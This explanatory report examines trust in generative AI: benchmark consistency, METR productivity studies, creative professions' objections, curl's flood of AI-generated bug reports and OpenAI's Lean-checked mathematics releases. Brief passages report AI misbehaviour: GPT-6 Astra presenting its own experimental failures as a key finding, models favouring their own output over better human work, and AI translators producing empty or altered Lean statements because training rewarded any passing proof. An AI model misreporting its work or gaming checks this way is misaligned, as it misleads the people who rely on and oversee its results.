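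AI models have improved a great deal since then, but doubts might not fade as errors become rarer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *Humanity's First Exam*. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ in details such as names or layout but have the same task and difficulty.

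Researchers put every question to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct.

Small error rates compound when someone uses a tool all day. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

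Users would struggle to predict these failures. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four questions, it usually made mistakes on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who has seen a tool succeed at a task therefore can't safely assume that it will succeed at a slightly different version. This makes it hard for even attentive users to judge how much to trust the tool.

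People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what a model can do, too. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of the original questions, and found that people and models struggled with different kinds. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. Someone who sees a model miscount mugs may conclude that it can't be trusted with harder tasks, although it may do many of them better than she can.

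Many of the wrong answers were also "almost right". In 40% of failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, though the share was 32% when a second AI model labelled the same failures. Most failures came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not label the correct answers, so it is unclear whether expressed doubt is a useful sign of a wrong answer.

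These results exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture. On groups of questions that used only text, the nine best models got all 16 answers right between 83% and 97% of the time. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested whether they could get 16 right in a row.

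Newer models also did much better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right for 50% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so for 74%. If progress continues at that pace, this reason for doubt may soon apply only to difficult work.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 difficult tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. If a person had submitted any of the results, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

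In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone reading only the write-up could easily have believed it. To find the mistake, they would have had to examine how the experiment worked, which takes much longer than reading a conclusion.

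Faulty work can still be useful. Even if every draft needed repairs, the programmer in the example would save time as long as the repairs took less than 15 minutes. Hong and colleagues agree that such output can help, but point out that a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. They dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this chart-making.

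A month later Epoch AI tested newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of these six met its standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. But in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, with 92% of groups entirely correct, and Fable 5.2 came ninth. Epoch AI's tasks all come from one small organisation, so other employers might get different results. Still, the change in ranking suggests that buyers can't tell from one test how dependable a model will be at another kind of work.

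Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If that is generally true, asking a model to check its own drafts won't remove the need for a human check.

### Users can misjudge whether AI saves them time

People who use AI every day may not know whether it makes them faster. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran an experiment in which sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026), but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

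These programmers overrated the tool, although complaints about almost-right code would suggest the opposite. One explanation is that they could see how quickly the AI produced code but not how long the task would have taken without it. People have to make the same comparison to answer a survey question about time saved.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It estimated that AI made tasks 18% faster for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and 4% faster for the new ones (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate alone establishes a speed-up.

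METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because AI had become so popular that the experiment no longer worked properly. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some participants also found it hard to record their time, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

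Programmers may also have become better at judging where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI for the task. The difference is modest and comes from the same flawed sample, but it suggests that programmers had some ability to predict where AI would help more.

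### Doubts that accurate answers would not remove

Some people who use AI tools would worry about them even if the tools never made mistakes. In a review of DORA's research, Harvey (2025, *DORA 2025*) wrote that the barriers to trust included concerns about loss of skill, loss of jobs and malicious use, as well as wrong code. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how much these concerns matter compared with accuracy.

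Concern about losing skills is partly concern about future accuracy. One in five developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said that AI tools had made them less confident in their own problem-solving. This doesn't prove that their skills had declined, but if skills do decline, checking will become slower and less thorough. If the programmer in the example came to need 20 minutes for a check instead of 10, the highest error rate she could tolerate would fall from 37.5% to 12.5%, so the tool would have to become much more accurate to remain as useful to her.

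Data leaks are a separate problem because they depend on what users put into the tool. A lawyer who pastes a client's confidential letter into a public chatbot may break her duty to the client even if the summary is perfect. Storer and colleagues suggest that careful developers hold back partly because they fear doing something irresponsible without knowing it. Most of the people they interviewed were unsure whether their employer had any policy on using AI for software development.

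It is also often unclear who is responsible for a mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* the judge fined the lawyers and their firm because they had signed and filed the brief. Responsibility is harder to assign when a doctor follows the advice of a tool that her hospital bought and a regulator approved, which may be why doctors in the AMA's survey wanted clear rules on liability. A person who expects to be blamed has more to lose from an undetected error than the company that sells the tool, and so has good reason to check its output more than seems necessary from the company's accuracy figures.

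### Does experience raise or lower trust?

Storer and colleagues concluded that developers trust AI more as they use it and learn its strengths and limits. Other surveys are consistent with this. Stack Overflow reported that 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI tools in 2026, compared with 62% of all respondents. Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern among the general public. Using AI had evidently not discouraged the programmers who didn't want to give it up for METR's second experiment.

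None of this shows that use creates trust, since people who like a tool tend to use it more and people it disappoints may stop. Storer and colleagues describe a study of Google's developers that has the same problem. Developers who often accepted an AI assistant's suggestions completed more code changes and spent less time looking for information, even after the researchers allowed for differences in seniority, programming language and type of work. Storer and colleagues inferred that developers who trust AI more are more productive. But accepting suggestions shows reliance, and a developer can rely on a tool without trusting it much if she tests everything afterwards. She may also accept more suggestions because the tool suits her work.

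The main evidence that experience lowers trust is the fall in trust that Stack Overflow reported between 2024 and 2025, while use was rising. An analyst at the company told VentureBeat (2025) that the fall was surprising because one would expect trust to grow as the technology improved. But the 2025 figures included people who did not use AI, which could explain nearly all of the fall.

The Decoder reports that 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrust AI's accuracy, hardly more than the 19.6% of all respondents who do. It also says that distrust grows with experience, but these developers were veterans of programming and may have used AI for no longer than anyone else. Professional developers were more favourable to AI tools than beginners were, by 61% to 53%.

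Experience may affect which tasks people trust AI with more than it affects how much they trust it overall. In the 2025 survey, only 4.4% of developers thought AI tools handled complex tasks very well, and about 40% rated them poor or very poor. About 76% did not plan to use AI to deploy or monitor software, but many more were willing to use it to search for answers or write documentation. A developer who learned these differences would trust AI more for some tasks and less for others.

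How well people learn this probably depends on how quickly they discover mistakes. A programmer who runs a test finds out within seconds whether the code passes. A manager who asks for a summary of a long report may never learn what it left out. Even the programmers in METR's study, who could test their code, had no similar way to check how much time they saved.

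## Why do some professions object to generative AI itself?

Members of several professions have objections to generative AI that better output would not remove. Doubts about accuracy should weaken as the tools make fewer mistakes, but some of these other objections grow stronger as the tools improve. If a company trained an image model on an illustrator's drawings without asking her, she has more to complain about once the model can imitate her well.

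### Opposition among game developers

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a yearly trade event, asks people in the games industry how generative AI is affecting it. The question measures acceptance rather than trust in the output. The table shows three years of results from GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026).

| Survey | Negative effect | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18% | 21% |
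| 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| 2026 | 52% | 7% |

The share who saw a mixed effect fell from 51% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, so most of the latest rise probably came from people who had been ambivalent rather than enthusiastic.

GDC warns that changes to its 2026 survey make comparisons with earlier years difficult. The survey had over 2,300 respondents, compared with over 3,000 in GDC (2025), and GDC tried harder to reach marketers, investors and others outside development. The wider outreach probably did not cause the rise in negative views. People on the business side were more favourable, with 19% of executives calling the effect positive, so including more of them should have made the results less negative. However, respondents presumably chose to take part, and people who were angry about AI may have been more eager to do so in 2026.

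Opposition was strongest in visual and technical arts (64% negative) and in design and narrative (63%), but 59% of programmers were also negative. Most programmers in Stack Overflow's surveys viewed using AI tools favourably, but a programmer can like her coding assistant and still think that AI is harming the games industry.

About 36% of GDC's respondents used generative AI in their jobs, with higher use among upper management (47%) than among people at lower levels (29%). An artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." A survey of adoption would count this artist as a user. GDC suggests that people like generative AI less the more they know about it, but it did not measure knowledge. Business professionals were also among the most favourable, even though many of them used it (58%).

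GDC also asked what guided people's decisions about using AI, and over 1,600 answered. About 30% of the answers opposed any use, mainly because of where the training data came from, energy consumption and the risk to jobs. GDC used an AI tool to sort the answers, so the 30% is a rough figure.

### Training without consent or payment

Generative models learn from huge collections of text and pictures, and companies gathered much of this material without asking the people who made it. The largest legal settlement over this practice so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed in 2024. According to the Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Judge William Alsup found in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions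 of books through pirate websites.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected some authors' complaints that the sum was too small, according to CADE's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. Even so, the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, lists the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November.

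Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement compensates authors and publishers for piracy rather than for training. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that Judge Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally. By that reasoning, a company could buy one copy of a novel, train a model on it and owe the author nothing more. Rights holders filed claims for about 91% of the books, so most were willing to take the money, but the case gave them no right to refuse the use of legally bought copies for training.

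Other judges may disagree with Alsup, and no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training because the parties settled. The ruling also leaves open what an illustrator can do if a company copied her pictures from public websites.

### Lost work and lost apprenticeships

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed about 800 of its members in January 2024. 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares may have been lower. Image models have improved a great deal since then, and the losses may now be greater. These illustrators' objections about consent and income are closely connected, because they compete with a product that may have been trained on their own pictures.

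In the games industry, the fear of losing work to AI has spread during a wave of layoffs that employers mostly attributed to other causes. GDC found that 28% of respondents had lost a job in the past two years. Of those affected by layoffs, 43% said their employer had cited restructuring, and only 6% said it had cited automation or AI. Employers may not give their real reasons, but these answers offer little evidence that AI has caused most of the losses so far.

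The threat to entry-level work is slower and harder to measure. A junior artist at a games studio might spend her first year drawing crates, trees and other background objects. If AI draws them, the studio saves her salary, but she loses the practice she needs to become a senior artist. Studios have little reason to pay for that practice when a rival can hire her afterwards, so the whole industry could run short of experienced people. Among roughly 50 students in GDC's survey, 74% were worried about their job prospects, citing the shortage of entry-level jobs and competition from laid-off professionals as well as AI.

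American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers feared that studios would use AI to produce a first draft and then hire a writer to rewrite it. Rewriting usually pays less than writing an original script, and the writer may lose the main credit even if she replaces most of the draft. If the draft was poor, she would do nearly all the work for less money. More capable AI would not have settled the dispute, because a studio with a good draft might not hire a writer at all.

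Actors feared that studios would scan their faces and bodies and use the copies instead of paying them for more work. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, said the studios had proposed to pay background actors for one day, scan them and then use the scans forever. The studios denied this and said their proposal allowed them to use a scan only in the film they had hired the actor for. SAG-AFTRA and the writers' union both won limits on AI in their contracts.

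Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Future of Artistic Labor* describes another fear, that actors will keep working but perform scripts that AI has assembled from the most typical plots and emotions. The essay is speculative, but its objection is to the quality of the job, so guaranteeing employment would not resolve it.

### The value of human authorship

Some people want works to be made by a person, however good the alternative is. Scientific American describes experiments in which people who learned how AI art is made then judged it less morally acceptable, but found the images no less attractive. Telling people that AI works had been exhibited, sold or praised did not make the works more acceptable to them. If people objected because they thought the images were bad, hearing about this success should have weakened their objection.

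Professionals often accept AI for some tasks in their own jobs and reject it for others. For *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), Rebecca Downes and two colleagues interviewed academics and communications staff about the tasks they give to AI. One marketer would use AI to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole show poster, because she thought that would take away the integrity of art. Another made infographics with it but would not generate pictures of products for sale, because buyers had to be able to trust those pictures. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a survey of US workers, found that some opposed automating content creation but welcomed help with repetitive work.

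### curl and the cost of reviewing

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and try to improve, though its maintainers decide which changes to accept. One such project is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that it has perhaps 30 billion installations.

From 2019 the curl project paid people who found security flaws. It paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and more than 15% of reports used to be valid. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people sent in large numbers of false reports generated by AI. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that seven maintainers were then receiving three or four reports a week and could spend hours to days on one.

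Stenberg's first remedies largely failed. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reported him as saying that a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could return with new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

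By April, invented reports had almost disappeared and the share of valid ones was back to 15% or 16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the payments may have helped, but maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same trend. Posting as bagder, Stenberg explained the shift by saying "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

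Better reports increased the team's workload. When 3.5 reports arrived each week and 5% described real vulnerabilities, the team had about three reports a week to rule out and a real vulnerability roughly every six weeks. At one report a day and 15%, it had six to rule out and one real vulnerability each week, for which somebody had to write a patch, trace the flaw's history and publish a warning. Volume then kept rising, and in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 Stenberg mentioned about ten new reports a day.

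AI has made reports of flaws much easier to produce than to assess. Finding and demonstrating a flaw used to take skill and time, which limited how many reports arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that a demonstration now takes "just a prompt or two" and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI.

In response, the curl project has handled minor vulnerabilities in public since 26 October so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. To limit incoming work, the project also allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their AI agents wrote. If so, reviewing these changes no longer helps to train future maintainers, a problem similar to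 the one with apprenticeships in the games industry.

Stenberg disagrees with people who urge him to ignore anything made with AI. Real flaws endanger users regardless of who or what found them, and he thinks ignoring them would betray those users. A fellow maintainer enrolled curl in a free scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service's first email listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic rated low in severity.

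### Energy use and distrust of AI companies

Energy use was among the main objections in GDC's survey, and one game design teacher refused to use AI tools because of it. Stenberg's talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026) also lists energy use among AI's problems, along with the strain that companies put on websites by copying their contents.

One person's use of a chatbot consumes little electricity. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, so a thousand requests would use about as much as a two-kilowatt heater does in seven minutes. Making video or running agents for hours uses far more. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would roughly double by 2030, mainly because of AI. The objection to AI's electricity use is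 therefore much stronger against the industry's growth than against a single request, although someone may still refuse to contribute to that growth.

Some professionals also distrust the people who run AI companies. In 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson said that she had declined a request from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to voice ChatGPT, and that the company had then presented a voice that sounded much like hers. Altman had added to the suspicion by posting the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI. OpenAI said it had hired a different actor before approaching Johansson and had not meant to imitate her, and it withdrew the voice.

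A month later Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told an audience that some creative jobs might disappear, but "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". She was referring to jobs that produced low-quality work, but artists who already thought companies had taken their work without asking could easily hear the remark as contempt.

These episodes concern what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call integrity and benevolence, rather than ability. Anthropic's use of pirated books is the best-documented example, because a judge ruled on it. Pew's surveys of the American public found that the distrust extends well beyond creative work.

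### Is the opposition moral?

Psychologists call an attitude moralised when people hold it as a matter of right and wrong and keep it even if the consequences turn out well. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% were opposed, and most of these opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. People who opposed one use also tended to oppose the others.

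The attitude also predicted behaviour. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary reporting that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less, in some cases more than 18 months after researchers measured their attitude. Because the attitude was measured first, it is less likely that people invented a principle to excuse not using AI. Other causes are still possible, such as a job in which AI is both unwelcome and of little use.

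The survey does not establish the same summary's conclusion that people who give several weak reasons for opposing AI are probably feeling rather than thinking. An illustrator who objects to how the training pictures were obtained may reject AI whatever its benefits and still accept a model trained on pictures that artists had licensed. The researchers asked whether benefits would change people's minds, but consent or payment might have had a different effect.

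In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that such a refusal could be reasonable and asks whether refusing AI is. Her supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, stresses in his introduction that only a minority treat AI as a moral issue.

*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes another way to separate practical from moral resistance. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults to rate ten occupations each from a list of 940. With current AI, 30% of the occupations had majority support for automation. This rose to 58% when respondents imagined AI that did the job better than people and far more cheaply, so the public's resistance to automating many jobs depends on performance. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites similar evidence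 that people weigh benefits against risks and give benefits more weight.

Friis and Riley classed about 12% of occupations as off limits to AI. An occupation qualified if respondents clearly agreed, on average, with statements such as that it should be closed to machines however advanced AI became. The group includes clergy, childcare workers and, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), artists. Each occupation had only about 25 ratings, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the classification of any single job.

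The respondents were also judging other people's jobs, and Riley cautions that they may feel less comfortable once automation starts. They put artists in a protected group, but probably few of them depended on income from art, so the study cannot show how much of artists' own opposition is moral.

### The case for using the tools

Practitioners who welcome AI also appeal to values, and their best arguments concern work that nobody would otherwise do. A solo game developer in Germany told GDC that AI was justified for anything too large for one person and a few freelancers, because not making the game would be worse. In that case no artist loses a commission, since there was no money for one. The argument is weaker for a studio that could pay artists, and the objection about training data still applies.

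A marketing consultant who described themselves as neurodivergent used AI to divide large projects into manageable tasks. For this person, a general refusal to use AI would bring back an obstacle that most colleagues do not face. Another respondent compared the reaction to AI with the alarm when film-makers began to use computer graphics. People can come to accept a new technique as a craft, but the comparison is imperfect because computer graphics did not depend on training software on other artists' films.

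A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic between servers, gave the strongest reply to concerns about the burden of bug reports, in a comment on Stenberg's post in April. Some of the bugs AI finds were more than ten years old, and attackers may already have known about them. Fixing them is exhausting, but the developer expects the backlog to shrink and future versions to need fewer urgent repairs. Developers can also run the same tools before releasing new code.

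Six months later, curl's maintainers had seen no such relief, and Stenberg expected the flood to continue for at least several more months. But nearly all the flaws were minor, and each repair made the software safer. The HAProxy developer may be right about the long run, but the maintainers have to get through the years until then.

### Which objections could be met?

Rules, payment or bargaining could meet much of this opposition, though seldom all of it.

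| Objection | What could meet it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training without consent or pay | Licences, payment and a right to refuse | Models already trained, and artists who would refuse at any price |
| Loss of jobs and income | Agreements on staffing, pay and digital copies of actors | Competition from firms outside the agreement |
| Loss of entry-level work | Paid training posts, with costs shared across an industry | Less need for the simple tasks on which beginners practised |
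| Burden on reviewers | Limits on submissions and money for more maintainers | Real flaws that somebody still has to fix |
| Energy use | Cleaner electricity and more efficient models | Growth in use that cancels the savings |
| Distrust of companies and leaders | Enforceable duties and outside checks | Suspicion based on past conduct |
| Loss of human authorship | Labels and contracts that protect human work | The belief that a person ought to have made it |

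Payment helps most when people object to a burden that others have imposed on them. Companies that depend on curl could pay for more maintainers now, and Stenberg has asked them to. Payment does less for an author who wanted the right to refuse, and nothing for a person who values making the work herself. The owner of a small Norwegian studio gave GDC more than one reason for not using AI. The studio might consider it later if the tools were ethically sourced and practical, but for now it had no use for tools that made its artwork, "because creating the game is what gives us joy".

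## Has openness from AI companies reassured professions and the public?

AI companies often respond to distrust by publishing more about what their systems do. In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical proofs, many in a form that a computer can check, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published cases in which their AI agents had misbehaved. But by September, several mathematicians who had praised OpenAI's work in May, or might have been expected to, were objecting to the company's conduct. Mathematicians should be among the easiest professionals to reassure in this way, since they can tell whether a proof is valid.

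### How OpenAI fell out with mathematicians

In mid-May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the company gave several mathematicians early access to the result and published their reactions. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, called the solution a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

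Ten more results followed at the start of August and were received less well. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of them used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One result, about how tightly balls can fill a space of many dimensions, depended on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller (2026) wrote in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that he had tried to raise the matter with OpenAI. The company had also said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least ten years, which it later corrected. These complaints apply even if every proof is correct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians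 had done their best to credit earlier work, and blamed the company's "big PR machine".

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster alleged the company had heard of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denied the work had influenced its proof. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Buckmaster as saying he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts the pair had put into its coding tool, Codex, and that he was not accusing anyone.

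According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the episode raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. This doubt is about integrity, so a correct proof does not remove it. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) reports that 24 Fields medallists wrote a letter of objection within days.

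OpenAI then approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers and another Fields medallist, Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stressed that members take no money and may speak publicly about anything that isn't confidential. The group's immediate task was to advise on a backlog of results. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

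AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Because the companies were doing it anyway, the group also set out how they should publish the results. A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The table compares some of the group's requests with that release, using figures from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

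| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Used an unreleased model |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released hundreds within a week of the request |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published them for ten results |
| Provide computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Provided complete ones for 42% |
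| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 |

AGMAI left the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed its advice, according to Сизов (2026) in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) was harsher, complaining in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He was largely right about the procedure, but the figure of 372 out of 4,000 gives at least a rough failure rate, and a company interested only in publicity would have had reason to omit it.

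### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions by fixed rules of logic, whether a professor or an AI model wrote it. Someone who runs the check does not have to take OpenAI's word for any of the steps, so a Lean proof reduces the need to trust OpenAI more than it gives people a reason to trust the company.

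The checking program can itself contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. But OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. About 45% of the papers came with some code, so those three were among roughly 400 without it. Leech and colleagues counted 14 further proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. These are only the errors found by then, and few people had read most of the papers.

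A more common problem is that the theorem in the code may differ from the theorem in the paper. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than ten is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist and so there are no exceptions. An AI model translating a hard theorem into Lean can produce an equally empty statement, by accident or because its training rewarded any proof that passed.

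In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's count, in which 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

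That leaves about 250 theorems for which somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. Xena recommends tests for Lean code written by AI, and noted in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on the October release. Checking the statements is much less work than reading every proof, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, but it still takes an expert.

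The same care applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture holds that a smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the proof of one counterexample passed a check in Lean, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean check does not cover that claim.

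Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may not match the formal proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that an AI model can change an argument while translating it, because the model succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result. The theorem is then proved, but the version people read could still contain a mistake. The paper's examples include OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) notes that other readers had worried that Lean had verified a weaker statement than the one OpenAI first published.

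Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (telling, for every program, whether it will ever stop), which no program can solve. Their result concerns all possible mathematical texts, so it doesn't indicate how often AI mistranslates real ones. Mathematicians face the same ambiguities when they read each other's papers and usually resolve them.

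No check of this kind can establish who first had an idea, or make anyone understand it. A mathematician can use a certified theorem as a step in her own work, but to solve a related problem she often needs to know why the theorem is true. AGMAI describes professional norms under which a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it and take responsibility for it, but a company can now publish a correct proof that nobody understands.

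Mathematicians have not rejected AI or formal proof on these grounds. Thirty-two of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard two weeks after the October release. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the libraries of formal mathematics. It also calls for lasting partnerships with AI companies, provided the mathematics community guides them.

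### "Raw research data"

OpenAI changed its approach on 26 October, when it announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. It published the mathematics at once and left researchers to organise themselves. It planned an outside group to interpret the computer science and held back the physics so that outside experts could write it up. According to Pearl, the company also said it did not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries.

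This met some of the earlier complaints but led to new ones. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese account of interviews by The Verge, describes researchers who thought the results important but were tired of the way OpenAI released them. Many wanted the whole field to focus on checking the results, and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts who controlled the process. The company had acknowledged that choosing the first shepherds "creates asymmetry of information". Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, said the mathematical result seemed well founded, but that he had not checked the Lean proof.

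A week later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) argued that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances. TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* reported that Altman refused to slow the releases, although academics had compared them to a "giant bomb".

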